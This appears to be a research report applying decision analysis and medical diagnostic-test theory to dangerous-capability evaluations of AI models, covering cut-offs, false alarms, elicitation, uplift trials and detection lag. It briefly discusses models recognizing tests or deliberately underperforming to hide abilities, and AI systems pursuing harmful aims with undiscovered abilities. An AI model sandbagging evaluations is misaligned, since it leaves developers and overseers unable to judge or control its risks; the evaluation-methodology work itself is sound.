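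A movable cut-off also makes the test useful over a much wider range of priors. If scoring costs $2 million and the developer always picks the best cut-off, the testing interval runs from about 0.32% to 56%, because an extremely low score could reassure even a very worried developer. The upper end deserves little confidence because it depends on how rarely a dangerous model gets such a score, and a model could also score low because the evaluators failed to bring out its real ability.

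### Starting from the wrong prior

The developer's prior may be wrong. Peter Barnett examines this problem in the forum post *When Should the Fire Alarm Go Off*, using the example of smoke detectors that turn on a building's sprinklers. He derives the same cut-off rule and also uses two normal curves two standard deviations apart. He then compares an alarm set with the correct odds of disaster to alarms set with odds 20 times too low or 20 times too high, for disasters costing up to 100,000 times as much as the precaution.

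He finds that underestimating the odds of a disaster can do much more harm than overestimating them, especially when the disaster is very unlikely but extremely bad. When the curves for smoke and dust overlap so much that the detector can hardly tell them apart, he suggests using a very sensitive alarm.

The asymmetry depends on the stakes and is absent from the running example, where overestimating the odds is slightly worse than underestimating them by the same factor. If the developer's odds are 20 times too low, it sets the cut-off at 2.61, misses 73% of dangerous models and loses an extra $14.9 million on average. If its odds are 20 times too high, it sets the cut-off at −0.38, flags 65% of harmless models and loses an extra $18.3 million.

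If escalation would prevent $100 billion of harm instead of $2 billion, underestimating the odds by the same factor costs an extra $144 million, while overestimating them costs only about $5 million. Excessive caution costs at most the $50 million price of escalating, but too little caution can cost up to p × B. Barnett's result is therefore a good reason to err toward a high prior when p × B is far larger than C. When the two are about the same size, as in the running example, the developer should aim for an accurate prior.

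### Why most alarms are false

With the original test, 86% of alarms are false, even though its false alarm rate, the share of harmless models it flags, is only 10%. Harmless models outnumber dangerous ones by 49 to 1, so the test flags about five harmless models for every dangerous model that exists.

Medical screening has the same problem. *Dichotomous tests* (2018), a UCSF textbook chapter, gives an example in which 10,000 women in their forties have their first mammogram. The test detects 75% of cancers and wrongly flags 7% of women without cancer. Of the 719 women with a positive result, only 21 have cancer.

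People make a similar mistake about negative results. The UCSF chapter describes a urine test for infections in babies that has a sensitivity of 80%. Doctors sometimes reason that since the test misses 20% of infections, a negative result has a 20% chance of being wrong. For a low-risk baby with a 2% chance of infection, the chance that a negative result is wrong is 4 in 837, or about 0.5%. In the running example, the probability of danger after a pass is likewise 0.45%, not 20%.

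Escalating after a flag is right as long as more than 2.5% of flagged models are dangerous. The developer could therefore accept up to 39 false alarms for every justified one, but the test produces only about six.

Judging a test by how often it is right would badly mislead the developer. The test gives the correct answer for about 90% of models, but passing every model without testing any would be correct for 98% of them, even though it is worthless because it provides no information about which models are dangerous.

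The European Society of Cardiology made this mistake in a 2013 guideline, which advised doctors to test for coronary artery disease only if its probability was between 15% and 85%. The available tests were right about 85% of the time, so outside that range, doctors would make fewer wrong diagnoses by not testing. Böttcher and Felder point out that this reasoning ignores the cost and harm of the tests, and assumes that treating a healthy patient does as much harm as treating a sick one does good. By the same reasoning, the developer would refuse a test worth $26.3 million because it is wrong more often than a guess.

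### When people stop listening

If six out of seven alarms are false, managers may learn to ignore them. Suppose a developer releases five models a year and its prior stays at 2%. It will have a false alarm about every two years and a justified one about every 12 years, so most of its managers will never have seen a justified alarm.

*The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* (Roulston and Smith, 2004) applies this objection to weather warnings, starting with a defence of the shepherd boy. If answering a cry costs six villagers an hour's work worth $10 each, and a wolf would eat three sheep worth $200 each, the boy should cry wolf whenever the chance of a wolf is above 10%. As many as 90% of his cries could then be false, but the villagers in the fable stopped responding after two or three false alarms.

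Roulston and Smith then let the share of people who obey a warning depend on the warning threshold, the forecast probability at which forecasters issue a warning. In their simplest version, all forecast probabilities are equally common and the share who obey equals the threshold, so if forecasters warn at 30%, 30% of people obey. When precautions cost very little, the usual rule would be to warn at almost any probability, but with imperfect obedience the best threshold is about 58%. This is close to the 60% that the UK's Met Office used for early warnings of severe weather.

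Raising the threshold can halve the average loss when confident forecasts are common and people are only mildly intolerant of false alarms. But it reduces the loss by less than 5% when the event is rare and people respond only to near-certain forecasts, because such forecasts hardly ever occur. Dangerous AI capabilities may well be closer to the second case.

The effect on the developer depends on how its managers behave. Suppose the share of alarms they act on is the square root of the share that are justified. They escalate after a third of alarms if one in nine is justified, after half if one in four is, and after all of them if every alarm is justified. The developer uses the graded score, and the value of the test is now:

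(share of alarms acted on) × (39s − 49f), in millions of dollars

At the original cut-off of 1.11, one alarm in nine is justified, so the test's value falls from $25.2 million to $8.4 million. The best cut-off is now about 1.8, where one alarm in four is justified and the value is $10.4 million. The higher cut-off raises the share of dangerous models that lead to escalation only from 27% to 29%, because the additional missed detections almost cancel out the better response to alarms. Most of the gain comes from wasting less money on harmless models.

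So the objection is correct and justifies a higher cut-off. But raising the cut-off recovers only $2 million of the $16.8 million that the managers' skepticism costs. Making the response binding, as in an if-then commitment, would recover the full $16.8 million.

Another remedy is to announce the probability along with the alarm. In the forum story *The Parable of the Boy Who Cried 5% Chance of Wolf*, the boy tells the villagers that there probably isn't a wolf, but they still call him an alarmist when none appears. Roulston and Smith also favor probability forecasts, which let forecasters report what they believe and leave the decision to others. A manager who hears "14%" should expect most such alarms to be false. But checking whether the 14% is right would take many alarms, and a developer has only a few.

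The evidence on how fast trust erodes is thin. In *Warning Systems in Risk Management*, Paté-Cornell (1986) presents a method for designing warning systems that accounts for people's memory of earlier alerts and weighs false alerts against the extra time an early warning provides. *Impact of cry wolf effects on social preparedness* describes a simulation of flood warnings in which more false alarms lead to less preparation and more damage. But the simulation assumes that trust depends on recent successes and failures, so it can't confirm that real people behave this way. Roulston and Smith say the relationship between false alarms and compliance is poorly understood.

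### Several responses, each with its own threshold

An alarm is easier to accept if the response is mild. O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, list measures that a developer can take with a model it has already released:

- block particular users or groups
- limit how much anyone can use the model
- remove features or filter the outputs
- prohibit certain uses
- shut the model down

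In one imagined scenario, a company reimposes hourly limits after people misuse its model, but exempts pre-approved emergency services and other safety-critical customers. Such preparation makes the response less disruptive, which lowers the threshold for using it.

With several responses, the developer should compare each one with the next cheapest. Moving up is worthwhile when the probability of danger exceeds the extra cost divided by the extra harm prevented. Suppose the developer in the running example has two milder alternatives to full escalation:

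| Response | Cost | Harm prevented if the model is dangerous | Best when danger is more probable than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on users and usage | $5 million | $1 billion | 0.5% |
| Limits plus restricted features | $20 million | $1.5 billion | 3% |
| Full escalation | $50 million | $2 billion | 6% |

The threshold for full escalation has risen from 2.5% to 6%, because the developer can now prevent most of the harm for much less money. The threshold for taking any action has fallen to 0.5%. At its prior of 2%, the developer should therefore limit users and usage. If full escalation were the only alternative, it would release the model without extra safeguards.

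Some responses are never worth using. If the middle response cost $30 million instead of $20 million, moving up to it would require a probability of 5%, but moving from there to full escalation would require only 4%. The developer should then skip the middle response and go straight from the mildest to the strongest when the probability reaches 4.5%.

A cheap response also makes the test less valuable, because cheap safeguards partly substitute for knowing whether the model is dangerous. Without a test, the developer now limits usage and expects to lose $25 million, compared with $40 million before. With the test, it still does best to escalate fully after a flag and release without restrictions after a pass, so it still expects to lose $13.7 million before paying for the test. The test's value therefore falls from $26.3 million to $11.3 million.

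A developer has this range of responses only while it controls access to the model. O'Brien and colleagues exclude models whose weights anyone can download, because restrictions on them are largely unenforceable. A developer about to publish a model's weights can't start with a mild response and strengthen it later, so it has to get the decision right before publication.

### A cheap screen before an expensive test

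The developer can also respond to a first signal by testing further. Doctors routinely do this for HIV, as *Time for a diagnostic sea-change* explains. They begin with a highly sensitive test, then confirm positive results with a test that rarely gives false positives. Only people who tested positive the first time need the second test, so it can be slow and expensive.

Suppose the developer can screen models with a set of written questions for $100,000. The screen has a sensitivity of 95% and a false alarm rate of 40%. The developer gives the original $2 million test only to models that the screen flags, and escalates only if both tests flag the model. If the two tests make their errors independently, both the sensitivities and the false alarm rates multiply:

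Combined sensitivity = 95% × 80% = 76%

Combined false alarm rate = 40% × 10% = 4%

The developer now pays for the expensive test only 41% of the time, so its average spending on tests falls from $2 million to $0.9 million. The screen would save no money if it flagged every new model. After testing costs, the two-stage procedure is worth $26.8 million, compared with $24.3 million for the expensive test alone. It also raises the share of alarms that are justified from 14% to 28%. Reversing the order of the tests would leave the accuracy unchanged but raise the average cost to slightly over $2 million.

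Requiring two flags is a mistake when a miss does enough harm. With the screen, the developer misses an extra 4% of dangerous models, and if escalation would prevent more than about $5.1 billion of harm, those misses outweigh the savings. Böttcher and Felder find the same pattern in tests for colorectal cancer. For a patient with a 2% chance of having it, they recommend requiring two positive stool tests if the benefit of treating a sick patient is between 2.3 and 20 times the harm of treating a healthy one. Above 20 times, they recommend treating after a single positive result on the cheaper test, because each confirmation misses some real cases.

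### When both tests make the same mistakes

Multiplying the rates is correct only if the tests' errors are independent among dangerous models and among harmless ones. Two evaluations of the same AI model can easily go wrong for the same reason. If both reward textbook knowledge, a harmless model that has read a lot of biology may trigger both. A study of an intestinal disease in sheep, *Estimation of the sensitivity and specificity of two serum ELISAs*, corrects for this by adding a covariance term, which measures how often two tests err together beyond what chance would produce:

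Combined false alarm rate = f₁ × f₂ + covariance

In the worst case for the developer, every harmless model that would trigger the expensive test also triggers the screen. The combined false alarm rate is then 10% instead of 4%. If sensitivity stays at 76%, the two-stage procedure is worth $23.8 million after costs, which is less than the expensive test is worth alone.

Correlation between the two tests' results on dangerous models has the opposite effect on this procedure. *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* explains that if the tests tend to agree, the second is more sensitive among cases that the first has flagged. The second test then misses fewer of the dangerous models that the first flagged, and combined sensitivity could reach 80%.

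A developer who escalates if either of two tests flags the model gains less from the second test when both tend to miss the same dangerous capabilities. Stryhn, Lind and colleagues (2000) describe this effect in *Conditional Dependence Between Tests Affects the Diagnosis and Surveillance of Animal Diseases*. They also describe how correlated false alarms reduce the benefit of requiring both tests to be positive.

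Suppose the developer buys a second $2 million test, as accurate as the first, and runs it on every model that passes the first. If the two tests' errors are independent, the pair has a sensitivity of 96% and a false alarm rate of 19%. After costs, the pair is worth $24.4 million, hardly more than one test alone.

A hidden factor can eliminate even this gain. *Understanding the effects of conditional dependence in research studies* (2016) analyzes how a factor that affects the sensitivity of both tests correlates their results. Elicitation, the effort evaluators make to bring out a model's best performance, could be such a factor. Suppose elicitation succeeds for half of dangerous models, and each test catches all of those. For the other half it fails, and each test catches only 60%. Each test still has an average sensitivity of 80%, but together they miss 8% of dangerous models instead of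 4%. The pair is now worth $22.8 million, so the developer would do better with one test and should spend the rest of the money on elicitation.

A second test helps most when it fails for different reasons than the first. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* notes that treating a positive on either test as a positive result catches the most cases when the tests' misses are negatively correlated, so that each test tends to catch what the other misses. So a laboratory trial with novices may complement a set of written questions better than a second set would, even if the second set looks more accurate on its own.

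Researchers who want to know how much two tests overlap would ideally measure the second test's accuracy separately among cases the first test flagged and cases it passed. The National Academies chapter on diagnostic tests says that medical researchers seldom do this and advises caution about recommended sequences of tests. Evaluators of AI models would find it even harder, because they would need models already known to be dangerous.

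## How accurately capability evaluations detect danger

The running example's 80% sensitivity and 10% false alarm rate are invented. To measure these rates for a real evaluation, researchers would need many models whose danger was already known. The studies below instead measure how far a score can understate what a model can do, or overstate how much the model helps people. A developer has to infer the error rates from this evidence.

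### Weak elicitation

An evaluation can miss a dangerous model if the evaluators do too little to bring out its ability. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, describe a cybersecurity benchmark (a standard set of tasks, usually graded automatically) on which OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of software flaws of a common type. Other researchers then gave the same model better scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and work in steps. The model then exploited 71% of the flaws in a single attempt and all of them in several attempts. A developer with a tripwire at 50% would have released the model after the first test and escalated after the second.

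Evaluators also limit how much computing a model may use. They usually do this by capping its tokens, the chunks of text that it reads and writes. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, measured what those limits hide. Working mainly at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), they gathered results for 12 leading models from April 2025 to April 2026 on seven benchmarks, though not every model took every benchmark. Each model made five attempts at each task with a large token budget. Within an attempt it could submit up to 999 answers, and it summarized its earlier work when its memory filled up. On the five benchmarks outside cybersecurity, the extra budget made the following difference:

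| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Extended budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
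| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The cybersecurity results matter most for dangerous capabilities. On 71 tasks that required breaking into a system to find hidden text, all ten models were still improving when they reached the cap of 50 million tokens. On one long attack on a simulated network, with a cap of 100 million tokens, three of the five models were still improving. The other two were the oldest, which had stalled at a low level, and the newest, which had leveled off at a high one. So even these large runs show only part of what most of the models could do, and the curves don't show how much is missing. Some evaluations now need hundreds of millions of tokens, according to AISI's *Optimal stopping*.

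More spending doesn't always help. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) reports that success on a set of hacking tasks rose with the budget, but unevenly. On a set of defensive tasks, the top-scoring model cost less to run than some of the others.

The extended runs may also overstate some dangers. McFadyen and colleagues counted a task as solved if any submitted answer was right, and in the cybersecurity tests the models received feedback on whether each answer had worked. On Humanity's Last Exam, the larger budget raised scores by 15.5 points with such feedback and 8.3 without it. This feedback is fairly realistic for hacking, since a hacker usually finds out at once whether a break-in has succeeded, but less so for growing a virus, where a novice may not discover a mistake for days.

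A lower score causes a miss only if it puts a dangerous model below the cut-off, so none of these figures is a sensitivity. On the graded score introduced earlier, harmless models average 0, dangerous models average 2 and the cut-off is 1.11. If weak elicitation lowers the dangerous models' scores by about 1.1 standard deviations and leaves the others unchanged, sensitivity falls from 81% to 40%, and the value of the test falls from $25.2 million to $9.1 million. Choosing a new cut-off recovers only about $1 million of the lost value.

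Incomplete elicitation makes it harder to tell dangerous models from harmless ones when it lowers the dangerous models' scores more. If both groups' scores fell by the same amount, the developer could lower the cut-off to match and detect danger just as accurately. McFadyen and colleagues give some reason to expect an uneven effect, since they find that evaluations with fixed budgets increasingly understate what models can do as the models advance.

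Models may also recognize a test or deliberately underperform on it. A larger budget doesn't solve this problem. It is also hard to establish how large the problem is, because a model that successfully hides an ability looks the same as one that lacks it.

### Scores that overstate the danger

A benchmark can also flag a model that would be of little use to an attacker. In a 2025 call for proposals, the grantmaker Open Philanthropy asked for evaluations with "construct validity", meaning that scores correspond to real-world performance. It also wanted tests that could confirm a serious risk as well as rule one out.

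*Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) explains why benchmarks can overstate or understate a model's capabilities. A task precise enough for a computer to grade is also precise enough to train a model on, so the score can rise without much improvement in the broader ability. Test questions also leak into training data. But a capable model may fail because it hits a login puzzle or a usage limit that a human accomplice could deal with in seconds.

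Their alternative is to give a model a few long, real tasks, help it past irrelevant obstacles and read the records closely. In their first experiment, an AI agent built a simple iPhone app and published it in Apple's App Store, with one avoidable intervention by a person. A test like this is good evidence that something is possible, but a single run gives little evidence of how often the model would succeed and none of the method's error rates.

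So far, evaluations appear to have overstated danger most clearly in biology. METR (2026), an AI evaluation organization, reports that in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 beat 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Yet in Hong and colleagues' trial that summer, only 5.2% of the novices with access to o3 and other leading models completed the core tasks.

Experts had expected much higher success rates. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 people before the results came out: 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The median forecast was that 12% of novices would succeed with the internet alone and 27% with AI as well. The virologists' forecasts were the furthest off, at 30% and 40%.

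Hong and colleagues suggest that benchmark questions, which experts write in technical language, are a poor guide to what novices can do with a model. Novices may not know what to ask, or may not notice when an answer is wrong. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, and 40% of the participants with AI never uploaded a photo of their work to the models.

Part of the gap came from the bad advice that Rodriguez and colleagues found in the DNA assembly task. The bench work looked like the main obstacle because only 12 of the 56 participants with AI who appeared to have chosen the right materials succeeded (21%). Some of the 56 had used the wrong fragments or method, though, and without them the success rate for the hands-on step could have been as high as 41%. If so, better advice alone could remove much of the obstacle, and a benchmark that overstated how much mid-2025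 models helped may be more accurate for their successors.

Overstating danger makes a test worthless only when false alarms become very common. In the running example, a test that flags 80% of dangerous models keeps some value until it also flags about 64% of harmless ones. For a test that flags 40% of dangerous models, the limit is about 32%.

### Later trials with people

Uplift trials compare people with and without AI to measure how much the AI improves their performance. They were rare until recently. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) listed only one controlled uplift trial among seven leading developers. In that trial, Anthropic gave groups of eight to ten people up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon.

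Small trials often miss real improvements. A trial that compares ten people using AI with ten people working without it has about an even chance of detecting an improvement of three-quarters of a standard deviation. An improvement of that size would put the average person with AI ahead of 77% of the people without it.

Zhang and colleagues found a 4.16-fold gain in accuracy on computer-based tasks when novices used AI models (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). The models alone often did better than the novices using them. A trial with people can therefore also understate the danger if real attackers are more skilled at using AI than the participants.

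Anthropic ran two uplift trials with Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026, one on virology protocols and the other on catastrophic biological scenarios. According to *Section 2*, an unofficial digest of the company's report, participants in the virology trial made an average of 4.3 critical errors with Mythos Preview, compared with 6.6 with the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. The average with Claude Opus 4.5, an even older model, was 5.6, so a difference of about one error between models may be noise. Nobody produced a complete protocol. In the scenarios trial, no plan both showed a large benefit from the AI and looked likely to succeed.

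These trials are more recent than the laboratory trial, but they tested planning, which is further from the harmful act. So they can't show whether a newer model would help more novices complete the laboratory work.

### How much a null result should count

Hong and colleagues' trial found no significant effect of AI on its main measure. The share of people who completed the core tasks was 0.79 times as high with AI as without it, but the 95% interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. The trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

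Suppose the developer's model either is harmless or doubles a novice's odds, with a 2% prior probability that it doubles them. Suppose also that the trial has the conventional 5% false alarm rate. The chance of a non-significant result is 64% if the model is dangerous and 95% if it is harmless. Such a result therefore multiplies the odds of danger by 64/95, or 0.67, and lowers the probability from 2% to 1.4%.

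The counts are stronger evidence than the word "non-significant". Nine people finished, four of them with AI. Given nine finishers, the probability of that split is about 25% if AI makes no difference and 10.5% if it doubles the odds of finishing. The counts therefore multiply the odds of danger by 0.42.

| What the developer takes from the trial | If a dangerous model doubles the odds | If it triples them |
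|---|---|---|
| Nothing (prior) | 2% | 2% |
| Only that the effect was not significant | 1.4% | 0.6% |
| The number who finished in each group | 0.85% | 0.33% |

At a 2% prior, the developer would release the model either way, but at a 4% prior the difference changes the decision. A developer who considers only statistical significance reaches a posterior of 2.7%, just above the action threshold of 2.5%, and escalates. One who uses the counts reaches 1.7% and releases the model.

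Even the counts leave out much of the evidence, most of which favors AI. In the cell culture task, 68.8% of participants with AI succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI multiplies the chance of completing the core sequence by 1.32, with a 95% interval from 0.69 to 2.35. Doubling the odds would multiply that chance by about 1.9, well within the interval, while tripling them would multiply it by about 2.7, which is outside it. The trial is therefore good evidence against a very large effect of mid-2025 models but only weak evidence against a moderate one.

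Forecasters also changed their estimates only slightly. Parry and colleagues had asked them for the probability that people would cause a disease outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 or did $1 trillion in damage. After learning the results, 26 of the 65 who answered again lowered their estimates, 30 kept them the same and nine raised them. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. When asked to imagine a later trial in which 25% succeeded with AI and 5% without, they put the risk at 0.7%. These changes are a poor guide to how much the estimated danger of a model should change, because an outbreak could also come from a laboratory accident or from experts who don't need AI.

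A developer with a newer model should give the null result even less weight. Hong and colleagues warn against using it as a worst-case estimate, and METR thinks it is still unclear whether such trials overstate or understate AI's effect outside the laboratory.

### What evaluations can and cannot establish

Barnett and Thiergart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think that failures of elicitation reflect a limit that more thorough testing can't remove. Evaluations give a lower bound on a model's ability but no upper bound, because when a model fails, there is no principled way to tell whether it would have succeeded with better tools, further training or a new way of using it. Barnett and Thiergart conclude that developers should not make evaluations the main way of ensuring safety.

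Barnett and Thiergart accept that evaluations could in principle assess misuse, if evaluators got more out of the model than attackers could. Evaluators might do this by testing versions of the model that attackers lack, such as one without safety training, as long as nobody steals the weights. But Barnett and Thiergart doubt that current evaluations meet this standard. They are more pessimistic about evaluating an AI system that pursues harmful aims of its own, because it might use abilities that no evaluator has discovered.

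In decision analysis, a developer can gain from a test that doesn't establish an upper bound. In the running example, a test that misses 60% of dangerous models is still worth $10.7 million because its alarms prevent so much harm, even though a pass proves nothing about the model.

This result rebuts the claim that such tests are useless, but Barnett and Thiergart don't make that claim, and their actual point is consistent with the calculation. A test that never raises a false alarm but catches only 40% of dangerous models is worth $15.6 million at a prior of 2%, and it is still worth buying at 0.3%. Above a prior of 3.9%, however, the developer should escalate without running the test, because a pass is too weak to justify release. A flag proves a lower bound on capability, which is a strong reason to escalate, but the absence of a flag does little to reassure a developer who is already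 worried.

The reply is weaker still if a test tends to miss the most harmful models, as it might if the most capable ones were best at hiding their abilities. Suppose half of dangerous models would cause $3.5 billion of preventable harm and the other half $0.5 billion, so that the average is still $2 billion. If the test catches 20% of the first group and 60% of the second, its overall sensitivity is still 40%. But with the usual 10% false alarm rate, its value drops from $10.7 million to $4.7 million, so an average error rate is not enough to value a test whose errors depend on how much harm a model would cause.

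### Why a weaker test can call for earlier action

Suppose the developer learns that weak elicitation has cut its test's sensitivity from 80% to 40%, while the false alarm rate is still 10%. The formulas for the testing interval give new limits:

| | 80% sensitivity | 40% sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the test at a 2% prior (EVSI) | $26.3 million | $10.7 million |
| Value after the $2 million cost (ENBS) | $24.3 million | $8.7 million |
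| Probability of danger after a pass, from a 2% prior | 0.45% | 1.3% |
| Release without testing below | 0.45% | 0.9% |
| Escalate without testing above | 9.9% | 3.5% |

At a prior of 2%, the developer should still buy the test and follow the result. At 5%, a pass on the weaker test lowers the probability of danger only to 3.4%, which is still above the action threshold. The developer would have to escalate after either result, so it should escalate now and save the $2 million the test would cost. A pass on the better test would lower the probability to 1.2%, so the developer could release.

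The weakness of the test removes the main reason to hold off on escalating, which was the chance that a pass would make escalation unnecessary, even though people often treat weak evidence as a reason to wait. A developer with a very low prior, such as 0.7%, should instead now release without testing, because the weaker test would catch too few dangerous models to justify its expense and false alarms.

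At a prior of 5%, a developer who doesn't know that the test has become weaker would run it and release after a pass. Its expected loss would be $67.8 million, compared with $50 million if it escalated immediately.

Anthropic's practice is consistent with acting early. According to MCNAIR, a group that reviewed the company's assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic already treats several models, including that one, as able to give significant help to people with basic technical training who want to make known chemical or biological weapons. It does so even though the largest public laboratory trial found no significant effect with earlier models. Anthropic's assessment now focuses on whether a model could replace or speed up expert researchers, and MCNAIR wants larger evaluations with human participants for that question.

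### Measuring the error rates

Researchers could measure sensitivity and false alarm rates by testing models of known ability. They would choose a harmless skill about as hard as the dangerous one, then collect some models that have it and some that lack it. Evaluators would test every model without being told which ones have the skill. Sensitivity is the share of models with the skill that they flag, and the false alarm rate is the share of models without it that they flag.

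Checking an evaluation's accuracy is difficult because it requires knowing what each model can actually do. For computer tasks, a much larger evaluation can partly show this. If a model solves a task with 50 million tokens, a smaller test that scored it as incapable was wrong. For laboratory skills, METR proposes running large trials about twice a year and using the results to check the benchmarks that developers run on every model. A new trial for each release is hardly feasible, since four leading models came out during Hong and colleagues' trial. But once a team has recruited participants, adding another model is straightforward.

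A few models are not enough to estimate a test's sensitivity precisely. If a test flags eight of ten capable models, the 95% interval for its sensitivity runs from about 44% to 97%. In the running example, the probability above which the developer should escalate without testing could then be anywhere from about 4% to 46%. If the test flags 40 of 50, the interval for sensitivity narrows to between 66% and 90%, and the range for the escalation threshold narrows to between 6% and 18%.

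Fifty models would also be less informative if many came from the same developer or one team designed all the tests. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, found that 52 of 71 published measurements of AI progress came from a single program. Such results can share the same errors, so they don't count as 52 independent checks. A test may also be accurate for models that clearly have or clearly lack a skill, but inaccurate for the borderline models for which a developer most needs it.

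Whether validation is worth paying for depends on the prior. Suppose the developer thinks its test's sensitivity is equally likely to be 80% or 40%. At a prior of 2%, it should run the test in either case, so learning the true sensitivity is worth nothing for this decision. At a prior of 5%, it should run the test if the sensitivity is 80% and escalate immediately if it is 40%, so learning the true sensitivity would save it an average of $8.9 million on this one release.

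## How much advance notice a signal gives

So far, escalation in the running example has prevented the whole $2 billion of harm. It can do that only if the stronger safeguards are working when the danger begins, and safeguards can take months to build. A correct signal can therefore come too late to help much. The numbers below extend the running example and are again illustrative.

### What a month of notice is worth

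Lead time is the time between a signal and the start of the danger. Suppose a dangerous model would do its $2 billion of harm evenly over 24 months of use. If the model is dangerous, each month of notice is then worth about $83 million, provided the developer needs that month to finish its safeguards. With a 2% prior probability of danger and a test sensitivity of 80%, there is a 1.6% chance that the model is dangerous and the test flags it, so a month of notice is worth about $1.3 million on average.

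If safeguards take six months to build and the model stays in use meanwhile, a signal that arrives just as the danger begins is six months late.

| Safeguards are ready | Harm that escalation prevents | Value of the test (EVSI) |
|---|---|---|
| When the danger begins | $2 billion | $26.3 million |
| 6 months later | $1.5 billion | $18.3 million |
| 12 months later | $1 billion | $10.3 million |
| 18 months later | $0.5 billion | $2.3 million |

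A signal's value reaches zero when safeguards arrive about 20 months late. By then so little harm is left to prevent that a 14% chance of danger no longer justifies spending $50 million. Notice beyond six months adds no value, because the safeguards would be finished before anyone needed them.

A developer may therefore prefer an earlier test to a more accurate one. With the usual 10% false alarm rate, a test with 60% sensitivity is worth as much as one with 80% sensitivity that gives its result six months later. The earlier test might use a partly trained version of the model.

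The developer can also gain time to build the safeguards by withdrawing the model. After a flag, the 14% chance of danger means an expected $11.7 million of harm each month, so the developer should withdraw the model if doing so costs less than that per month.

Some safeguards could take much longer than six months. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models a laboratory that must do safety research before it can keep the monthly risk of losing control of its AI below a ceiling. In this scenario, the research takes at least 17 months even if the laboratory devotes all its computing power to it. Nobody has measured how productive such research is, and the 17-month figure relies on other people's judgments. But if the safeguards in the running example took that long, and work on them began only when the danger did, the test would be worth just $3.4 million.

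### How late detection is likely to be

Bova and colleagues built their mathematical model to show how evaluators can fall behind. It places every AI model on a single scale of danger, y. The test sensitivity function, r(y), is the rate per unit of danger at which the tests detect danger at each point on the scale. Because it is a rate, it can be greater than 1, unlike the sensitivity in the running example.

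Evaluators take the highest level of danger that any test detects, ŷ, as their estimate of the model's danger. If the model's true level is yₜ, the estimate can be no higher than y only if the tests detected nothing between y and yₜ. The chance of that is:

P(ŷ ≤ y) = exp( −∫ r(u) du ), with the integral running from y to yₜ

If the detection rate is a constant k, this becomes e^(−k(yₜ − y)). Evaluators then underestimate the danger by about 1/k on average, which is the bias of the estimate. Replacing y with a danger threshold gives the chance that a model has crossed the threshold undetected.

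Bova and colleagues illustrate this with a danger scale from 0 to 10 and a threshold at 5. They assume that AI models become one unit more dangerous per time step. They compare strong testing with weak testing, which has a quarter of the detection rate (rates of 2 and 0.5 reproduce the paper's results). In a second scenario, the evaluators lack the resources to build tests for the worst dangers, and the detection rate falls to 0.1 above a danger level of 6.

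| | Strong testing | Weak testing |
|---|---|---|
| Steady testing: expected lag | 0.5 steps | 1.5 steps |
| Steady testing: chance of missing the crossing | almost none | just under 10% |
| Testing thins out above 6: expected lag | just under 0.5 steps | 1.27 steps |
| Testing thins out above 6: chance of missing the crossing | about 10% | 40% |

When testing is weak, sparser tests lower the expected lag without improving detection. The average covers only the crossings that evaluators detect, and with sparser tests they miss most of those they would otherwise have detected late.

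Suppose a step takes three months, the danger in the running example begins at the threshold, and the safeguards work as soon as the developer detects the crossing. Under steady but weak testing, a dangerous model would do about $0.5 billion of harm on average, either before the tests detect it or because they miss it. If testing becomes sparser, the average harm is about $1 billion. An evaluator who reported only the average lag would hide this difference.

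Moving the threshold up to a level that few tests cover increases the chance of a miss to more than 80%. Concentrating the tests on the worst dangers gives evaluators little sign of a rising trend before the threshold and delays detection of the crossing by about one step. Bova and colleagues therefore recommend splitting a fixed budget between tests near the current level of danger and tests of more severe dangers. They also warn that starting late is expensive, because evaluators must build the same tests in less time and with less idea of how fast danger is rising.

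The model leaves out false alarms by assuming that a test for a danger beyond the AI model's ability never gives a positive result, so extra tests can only help. That is reasonable for a test in which the AI model must complete a dangerous task, but not for an easy set of biology questions. A developer therefore can't use the model to decide how many false alarms to accept in exchange for earlier notice. Bova and colleagues also don't estimate r(y) for any real evaluation. They considered published tests by two evaluation organizations but concluded that the results did not fit the model's assumptions well enough.

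### When the budget excludes the hardest tasks

A follow-up, *On Forecasting Lags in AI Risk Evaluation* (Bova, 2025), uses METR's data on AI progress. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a human expert needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. The paper simulates testing every three months from 2025 to 2030, based on METR's early trend, in which the time horizon doubled about every seven months.

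In METR's data, doubling the length of a task roughly doubled the cost of having a model attempt it. In the simulation, a full evaluation includes tasks ranging from those the current model completes 90% of the time to those it completes 10% of the time. When the budget is too small, the evaluators drop the hardest tasks first. The capability threshold is a time horizon of 2^20 seconds, or 291 hours (about 12 days of nonstop work).

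Bova compares two ways of estimating ability from the results. One is a weighted benchmark score, which adds up success rates and gives harder tasks more weight. The other is METR's method, which fits a logistic (S-shaped) curve to success rates at different task lengths and finds the task length where the curve crosses 50%.

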